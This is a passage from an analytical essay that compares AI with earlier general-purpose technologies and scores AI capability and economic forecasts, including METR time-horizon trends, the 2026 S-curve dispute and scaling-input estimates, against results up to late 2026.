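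Productivity surged about forty years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened. A forecaster who read Crocker's summary in 1901 and expected a national boom by 1910 would have been right about the cause but a decade early, which was a smaller mistake than looking at the statistics in 1910 and dismissing electricity. A better theory could not have supplied the date, because it depended partly on a war and on immigration law. David stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* how contingent such transitions are. His comparison with computers held up well, since American productivity growth revived in the 1990s, more than twenty years after the first microprocessor.

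### Four technologies scored on the evidence of their day

The table counts only uses and inventions that already existed in the year given. This rule is stricter than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's wording, "potential for pervasive use", which is too loose for a forecaster because an enthusiast for atomic energy in 1955 could have listed many potential uses.

| Technology | Use across industries | Continuing improvement | Inventions in the industries that use it |
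|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1900 | Strong: lighting, trams, telegraphs, printing, textiles and metalworking | Strong: factory motors went from under 1 horsepower to over 100 in about ten years | Strong: aluminium smelting, and factories laid out around groups of motors |
| Nuclear energy, 1955 | Weak: weapons, a submarine and radioactive tracers | Strong: from the first chain reaction to a working submarine in 13 years | Partial: medical and industrial uses of tracers, but almost nothing based on reactor power |
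| Spaceflight, 1965 | Weak: governments and a few communications companies | Strong: from the first satellite to the first person in orbit in under four years | Partial: weather pictures and live transatlantic television |
| Computing, 1967 | Strong: banks, airlines, insurers, factories, laboratories and armed forces | Strong: components per chip were doubling about every year | Strong: airline reservation systems, automatic cheque sorting and computer-controlled machine tools |

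All four technologies score well on improvement, because a technology becomes the most prominent of its era partly by advancing fast. A forecaster therefore can't use improvement to decide which era's technology to trust. Electricity and computing score much higher than nuclear energy and spaceflight on how many industries used them and what those industries invented with them.

Nuclear energy was weak as a general-purpose technology because it gave customers the same electricity as before, which opened up no new inventions. American utilities correctly assumed that a reactor was "just another way to boil water", as Ruttan (2006) puts it in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*. If a factory spends 3 per cent of its costs on power, even free electricity saves it only 3 per cent. Electric motors had offered the factories of 1900 a similarly small saving on power, but a much larger one from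 reorganisation. Reactors small enough for cars and aircraft would have made more inventions possible, but engineers already knew how heavy the shielding would be.

Spaceflight in 1965 is a harder case, because some of the evidence was secret. According to Ruttan, the first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed a larger area than all the American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. A forecaster who knew about this secret programme might have rated satellites more highly. The public evidence still favoured satellites over astronauts, since no industry was buying anything that required a person in orbit.

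The scores are vulnerable to hindsight because anyone who assigns them today knows what happened. The rule about existing uses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, and four cases is a very small sample. A fairer trial would ask people to score descriptions of technologies with the names and dates removed, though they would probably still recognize a nuclear reactor.

The strict rule requires evidence of wide use, which excludes atomic cars but also excludes technologies that are still young, such as the early internet. Electricity would have scored poorly in 1882, when Edison's station had 59 customers. In 1960, military and related buyers still made almost 80 per cent of semiconductor purchases, so chips and transistors looked like specialised products. The engineers who demonstrated the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1972 expected people to use it for sharing data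 and research. Neither they nor their sponsors foresaw that its main use would be personal and commercial email.

### Nuclear power on the list, electricity off it

Economists usually apply the label "general-purpose technology" after the outcome is known, and even then they disagree. Ruttan lists six: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He credits all of them with a pervasive effect on American productivity, yet in the same paper he reports that nuclear power had stopped expanding by the end of the 1970s and doubts that it can become cheap enough to lead economic growth. *Review article*, an assessment of the book Ruttan was summarising, found the underlying research too casual to support his conclusions. That criticism seems fair for nuclear power, but the space industries have a better claim to the label because satellites serve many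 other industries.

Ruttan expected molecular biology and biotechnology to supply the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. He admitted that in the mid-1970s he would have attached little importance to research on artificial intelligence. If a specialist in general-purpose technologies could overlook AI then, the theory doesn't make candidates easy to identify.

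Other economists had added lasers, the factory system and mass production to such lists. David and Wright worried that the lists had grown too long, and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested treating some entries as parts of larger ones. This is sensible, but it lets anyone defending a technology draw its boundaries to suit their case.

Patent records ought to make the argument more objective, because patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, and a general-purpose technology should attract citations from many fields. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied this test in 2004 to electrical patents that American companies had obtained in the 1920s, and rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology, according to Petralia (2018).

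Their result probably reflects how patents work more than how electricity was used. Goldfarb and colleagues explain that the citations came from patents of 1976 to 2002, roughly fifty to eighty years after the 1920s patents they cited. By then, someone who put a motor in a new machine had no reason to cite a patent that old. Patents also record inventors but not users, so they would not show that a factory had rearranged its machines. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) responds with Swedish data showing that electrification made industries more energy-efficient where they used electricity for several purposes. That supports the usual view, though the data measure efficiency rather than invention.

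Rejecting the patent method because it gives the wrong answer about electricity is circular, since the method is supposed to test whether electricity qualifies. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, searched three million American patents for general-purpose technologies, and their measures contradicted one another. Petralia concludes that either no technology meets the theory's criteria or the existing measures are unsuitable. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that there is no agreed list of general-purpose technologies to check a measure against.

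Treating the criteria as matters of degree may help. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) applied them to electricity and information technology and found that electricity spread more widely, while information technology improved faster and prompted more inventions. A forecaster can use this comparison without deciding whether either technology counts as general-purpose.

### AI on the same criteria

Goldfarb and colleagues provide the most useful evidence about AI, because they gathered it before AI became the most prominent technology. They took 21 technologies from the "hype cycle" lists that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995, and searched about 200 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019 for the skills each technology requires. Four measures stood in for the three criteria:

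- how evenly the jobs were spread across industries
- how many of them were research jobs
- what share of the technology's jobs were in research
- how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries

Machine learning, together with related skills such as data science and language processing, ranked at or near the top throughout. By 2019 it was ahead of telecommunications, which other researchers already considered a general-purpose technology. Cloud computing and robotics also did fairly well. Most of the others, including blockchain, 3D printing and virtual reality, looked unlikely to qualify in their existing form.

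Every technology in the comparison had generated enough excitement to get onto Gartner's lists, so excitement alone doesn't explain the ranking. This makes the comparison a better test of the era-technology error than a study of AI by itself. But employers follow fashion when they write job advertisements, and researchers whose jobs require machine learning may only use it as a tool. The method also ranks technologies against one another and sets no threshold for counting as a general-purpose technology.

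Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much work language models could affect. They divided American occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would let a person do each task much faster at the same quality. By their estimate, about 80 per cent of workers could do at least a tenth of their tasks much faster, and about 19 per cent could do at least half of them much faster.

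Most of the estimated effect was itself a forecast, because it depended on software that developers had yet to write. Workers could do about 15 per cent of all tasks much faster with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent with additional software built around the models. Motors in the factories had likewise been worth much more once someone had redesigned the building. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, whose models they were rating.

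Exposure measures what is technically possible, not how many people will adopt the technology or when. A similar study in 1900 could have found that electric motors were able to drive nearly every machine in American factories, although they drove fewer than one in twenty at the time.

Business use of AI was spreading quickly but unevenly by 2025. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7 per cent in early August 2025. About a quarter of firms in the information industry used it, roughly ten times the share among hotels and restaurants. Electric motors took about sixteen years from their first use in factories to approach 5 per cent of drive power. AI seems to be spreading faster, although the two figures measure different things, since a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee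 drafts letters with it. Most businesses already have the computers and connections AI needs, so they can start using it without rebuilding anything.

The productivity evidence is mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on the earnings or hours of Danish workers in 11 occupations, although users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. The results may differ because the support company had built the assistant into the job, whereas many of the Danes had a chatbot but kept the same routine. David's account would predict this difference.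 Both studies examined models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) think that AI could be as disruptive as steam power or electricity, but that it is too early to judge its full effects, because those technologies took decades to change the labour market. They also found that American work changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Computers met all three criteria and were spreading throughout those years, so a general-purpose technology does not necessarily cause unusual upheaval in employment.

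Other industries have begun to invent with AI. By 2023 the company Casetext was selling legal research tools built on language models. Biologists widely use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, which earned two of its developers at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 the drug company Insilico Medicine published results from a 71-patient trial of rentosertib, a lung drug. AI had helped to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works. Even so, nuclear energy had produced little comparable to this range of inventions by 1955.

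By the rule used for the earlier technologies, AI therefore scores strongly on all three criteria. Its record resembles that of computing in 1967 much more than that of nuclear energy in 1955. That is a good reason to expect AI to affect many industries, and to doubt that AI forecasters are repeating the mistake of atomic forecasters, who imagined uses where hardly any existed.

### Breadth without a date or a ceiling

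A forecaster who correctly identifies a general-purpose technology still doesn't know when its effects will arrive. The cost of replacing buildings delayed the effects of electricity, and software is much cheaper to replace than a factory, so AI's delay could be far shorter. But laws, training and habits also have to change, and the theory doesn't specify how long any of those changes will take. Ruttan adds that a measurable effect on productivity often appears only when the technology is approaching maturity. If so, weak productivity figures don't show whether a technology will eventually matter enormously.

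The criteria also don't indicate where improvement will stop. "Continuing improvement" describes a technology's record to date, and the early part of an S-curve satisfies it as well as an exponential does. According to Ruttan, coal-fired generating units stopped growing at around 1,000 megawatts in about 1960 because boilers couldn't withstand higher temperatures and pressures. Commercial jets reached maturity with the Boeing 747. Both technologies continued to serve the whole economy after their performance levelled off.

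Growth in use can also slow. After 1973, industry still used electricity for nearly everything, but demand for it grew far more slowly than the nuclear forecasters had assumed.

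## Forecasts about AI compared with results to December 2026

The theory of general-purpose technologies can't predict when AI will have its effects, but many forecasters have tried, mostly by extending trends as Stine did. Enough of their dates have passed to check some of the forecasts. AI systems improved faster than most forecasters expected, but forecasts of dramatic early effects on jobs have mostly been wrong.

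### Forecasts built on trend lines

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the best-known extrapolations. He compared GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a clever high-school student. The computing power behind the models and the efficiency of their training had grown steadily, so he expected another jump of about the same size by the end of 2027. He thought models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by then, and that believing this required only trusting straight lines on a graph.

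*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, assumes that progress will speed up. In the scenario, a leading company fully automates coding early in 2027. Its AI systems then take over the research on their successors, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every intellectual task. If each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next, progress looks more like Stine's hyperbola than an exponential.

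Much of the argument since then has concerned one measure, the time horizon, from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's staff give a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

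Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper, which put the horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 200 times as long as 50 minutes, so the prediction required between seven and eight doublings, which would take about four and a half years at the old rate.

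According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and the human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of professional work, though people often read it that way. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

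Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasts that depend on the same graph share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against such forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small. But they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. A model can improve in months, while organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They note that factories took decades to reorganise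 around electric motors, and they expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. They also distrust benchmarks, because passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job.

They accept that people will use AI widely and mainly think other forecasters have the timing wrong, so their criticism is closer to the one that fits Edison in 1878 than to the one that fits the atomic car. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and technology, makes the broader comparison in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), which includes nuclear fission and supersonic flight among the inventions that people expected to dominate and that didn't. He has also argued that the rapid improvement of computer chips gives people false expectations of progress in other fields.

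Defenders of fast timelines reply that the decisive step in *AI 2027* happens inside a few AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems can learn much of the work people do only by being used in the real world, which takes time. Because the two sides disagree more about AI's effects than about its capability, a fair test has to score capability and effects separately.

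### Capability has outrun most forecasts

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold a year, compared with about threefold when they doubled every seven months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given about six hours, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

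The broadest scoring of recent forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

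In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults. The result for *AI 2027* comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo review their own forecasts.

| Capability forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
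| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

The largest error is in mathematics, where the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027. He says his forecasts were too slow partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between that trend and the slower one, but the faster trend continued.

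*AI 2027* is the main exception, since progress has been slower than it predicted. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, models gained only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast by mid-2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that progress is several months ahead of the scenario, but it relies on one number, METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged many. By their measure the scenario overestimated the pace by a third to a half, a small error compared with those in the nuclear forecasts. But its boldest predictions are for 2027, so nobody can score them yet.

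Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast of a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months of making the forecast, she considered it much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, whereas doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February would have given about 75 hours by then. The old and new task sets evidently don't give interchangeable results, and METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old one.

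### The S-curve dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR considered state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term.

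An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to that value, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours.

The result depended heavily on the fitting method. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 10 per cent error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon but 12 seconds for a two-minute one, so once squared it counts 3,600 times as much for the better model. The models of the last year or so therefore largely determined the curve, and their horizons had risen in roughly a straight line. The S-curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve had been fitted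 to minimise squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They also tested the curve on the data they had used to fit it.

Their second model was more interesting:

time horizon = a × base ability × (1 + b × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from ordinary training on large amounts of data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and a and b are constants. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

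This resembles the envelope curve for speed, in which the overall trend lasts only as long as successors keep arriving. Ge and colleagues analyzed a simpler version of the model, in which ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They proved that ability keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. In that version the percentage growth rate can only fall, as in a single S-curve, but the measured rate had risen since 2024. The full model can fit this rise only because it switches reasoning on partway through.

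New measurements soon contradicted the first curve. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, more than six weeks before the date on the paper. At about five hours, that model was at or slightly above the implied ceiling, but it was not among the 15. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from an American think tank, says that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". That claim was slightly premature, because the new models still had to be measured. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks later, with an estimate of 12 hours and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval was above the ceiling.

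The second model's predictions were not distinctive until July 2026. For November, METR's old exponential trend predicted a time horizon of only about six hours, and the second model predicted less, but the best public models had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. Neither plateau occurred when predicted. Ge and colleagues had called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that the data could not rule out a slowdown, but wrong about short-term growth.

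Scott Alexander ridiculed the paper on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, giving it first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame" ahead of the solar and birth-rate forecasts. He accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but says it need not happen "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He thinks anyone who says AI won't reach some level should either model what will stop it or explain why Lindy's law shouldn't apply. This is a reasonable demand, although it applies equally to people who say AI will reach that level. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, which makes him a party to the dispute. His list contains only S-curves that people announced too early, and a list of exponentials that people trusted for too long would include the nuclear forecasts.

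A better test is how well each curve predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test in April to four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked the predictions for the following six months, added another data point and repeated. Three measures, including METR's time horizon and Epoch's index of many benchmarks, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The most accurate fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves were almost as accurate, so the test couldn't identify a precise growth rate.

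None of the eight curves was an S-curve, though some could have shown a slower recent trend. The three accelerating measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

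Some of the earlier acceleration may come from the time scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models were past that easy range by early 2025. Outside it, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of time, so the scale can't explain much of the growth since then.

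The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test for the bias that would arise if METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

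### Benchmarks and real work

Models do much worse where a computer can't check the answer. METR's November tests included two tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

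In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimates that benchmark trends implied an 80 per cent time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends suggested.

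Naam's ratios are probably too large. He derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index rather than from METR's own tests. Todd had predicted an 80 per cent horizon of 6 hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. Using 6 hours would reduce the gap with OpenAI's figure to about 30-fold. Critics have also suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible. Even so, a 30-fold gap would be a serious problem for anyone who reads the time horizon as a measure of ordinary work.

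### Forecasts of economic and social effects

AI companies have earned money faster than most people expected, but forecasts of quick changes to employment have failed. The two forecasts about workers in the table come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects prominent predictions.

| Economic or social forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
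| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | No large effects on GDP or employment yet | None so far |
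| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Judged a miss |

By August 2026, only 5 of the Ledger's 12 forecasts had been settled. One had come true, the forecast that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That is a low hit rate of 20 per cent, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five is too few to support any general conclusion. Some of the misses are mainly errors of timing. Todd found that what company leaders promised within six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months.

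The split between capability and effects resembles Wise's finding that predictions from 1890 to 1940 were more accurate about technology than about its consequences. The direction of error is less consistent for AI forecasts. Forecasters underestimated revenue, which is an economic effect, but Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The absence of large effects on GDP and employment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also fits *AI 2027*, which put its largest changes in 2027 and later. It does little to decide between the two accounts, because the years in which they clearly disagree have only just begun.

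Forecasts of later effects also depend on how demanding the milestone is. Suppose AI outperforms the best professionals in 95 of 100 occupations by 2032 but in the last five only by 2050. A forecaster asked when AI will do so in all 100 should say 2050, although most of the change would have come 18 years earlier.

### Why a record of low forecasts settles little

Most capability forecasts have so far been too low, the opposite of the era-technology error. But the past two years of results are poor evidence about the next ten, because a trend that will stall in 2029 can beat forecasts until then just as one that will continue until 2040 can. Forecasters of spaceflight were in this position in 1961, when progress had outpaced most of their timetables but the speed record would stop rising eight years later. Anyone who concludes from Todd's scores that forecasters should now simply raise their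 estimates is repeating the advice Clauser gave in 1967.

Most of the forecasts with results also looked only one or two years ahead, whereas the famous nuclear forecasts looked about 25 years ahead. Differences in the assumed rate matter much more over longer periods. For example, a task that takes a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, is 74 times as long as METR's 27 hours. Models would reach that length in autumn 2028 at one doubling every 3.6 months, but not until summer 2030 at the old seven-month rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It had not done so by November 2026, though the prediction has about a year left to come true.

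These scores don't test whether people absorbed in AI are missing other technologies, because Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo, and AI Forecast Ledger all start from forecasts about AI. A researcher could count how many items in general foresight reports from 2015 and 2025 concern AI. A sharp rise would show that forecasters were giving AI more of their attention, but it would not prove that they were wrong to do so.

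## What drives AI progress and what could slow it

In 1961 an engineer could have learned more about future speeds by asking what produced each past increase and what the next one would cost than by extending the curve. Those questions are harder to answer for AI because companies keep many of the figures secret. But published estimates are good enough to show which parts of the trend depend on money and which might continue without it.

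### What goes into a better model

A company can improve a language model by using more computation to train it, by finding methods that need less computation, or by collecting more and better data. Epoch AI's researchers produced most of the public estimates of how fast these inputs grow, mainly in 2024 and 2025:

- The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.
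- The cost of the most expensive training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues.
- Chips have delivered about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year.
- The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. This is the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose data would also fit anything from 5 to 14 months.
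- The largest sets of training text have grown about 3.7-fold a year.

Computation grows 4.5-fold a year. Bigger budgets and better chips together explain about a threefold yearly increase, and longer training runs and more efficient use of the chips account for much of the rest. Multiplying the growth in computation by 2.8-fold yearly growth in efficiency gives almost 13-fold growth a year in what researchers call effective computation.

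### Why steady progress needs growing budgets

During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that researchers score these predictions by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then averaging the results. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of L means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L).

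*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls along a power law as computation, model size and data increase. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to computation^(−0.05). Each tenfold increase in computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

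Some observers conclude that AI capability rises roughly with the logarithm of resources. On this view, budgets grow exponentially, and each time they multiply by the same factor, capability rises by about the same amount. These gains can look linear or exponential depending on the measure, since the same gain may add a fixed number of points to a benchmark index and double the time horizon.

If this is right, AI progress would slow when budgets stop growing but would not stop completely the way the speed record did. The table gives a rough estimate of the slowdown, assuming progress is proportional to the logarithm of effective computation.

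| Scenario | Growth in effective computation per year | Pace compared with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 12.6-fold | 100% |
| Budgets stop growing, chips and methods keep improving | 3.6-fold | 51% |
| The same, but methods improve only 1.5-fold a year | 2.0-fold | 26% |
| Budgets stop growing, methods improve twice as fast | 10.2-fold | 92% |

The third scenario is plausible because researchers need computation to test new methods, so a frozen budget could slow their discoveries too. The fourth shows why AI's contribution to research matters so much. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, that could almost make up for the lost growth in spending.

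The logarithmic view describes one way of training, but companies can also change the method. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. OpenAI's rivals made similar changes at about the same time and also let models compute for longer before answering, so Epoch AI could not cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

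Part of this gain may be hard to repeat. A company can increase its reinforcement learning computation 50-fold without a bigger budget by raising it from 1 per cent of training computation to 50 per cent, but it can do that only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computation.

### Apollo's budget and Anthropic's

NASA received about 4.4 per cent of US federal spending at its peak in 1966, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the economy. Its share of federal spending fell to 2.3 per cent in 1969 and to about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s. The government ended production of the Saturn V Moon rocket and cancelled three planned landings. After December 1972 nobody went beyond low Earth orbit until Artemis II in 2026. Crewed spaceflight regressed after the funding fell, and for half a century NASA could not repeat what it had already done.

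AI companies are spending on a larger scale than the Apollo programme, which cost about $300 billion in today's money. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's securities filing.

NASA depended on one government, which lost much of its reason to pay when it won the race to the Moon. Anthropic has customers, and thousands of businesses would have to lose interest in AI to produce a comparable fall in revenue. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about twelvefold from a year earlier, and its operating loss was only $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge.

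But the commitments assume much more growth. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue growth also slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. That is still extremely fast, but American utilities in the early 1970s also made long commitments because demand had always grown. The reactor boom may therefore be a better comparison than Apollo, since the reactors worked and sold but buyers had ordered too many.

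### Which limit would bind first

The most thorough public estimate of the physical limits is still Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. It compares the largest training run each limit would allow in 2030 with the one that produced GPT-4.

| Limit | Best published estimate | When it would bind on past trends |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's in 2030 | About 2030 |
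| Chips | 50,000 times as large | Soon after 2030 |
| Data | 80,000 times as large, counting images and video as well as text written by people | Soon after 2030 |
| Capital | $1 billion for one run by 2027, growing 2.4-fold a year | By about 2035, probably earlier |
| Regulation or agreed slowdowns | None | At any time |

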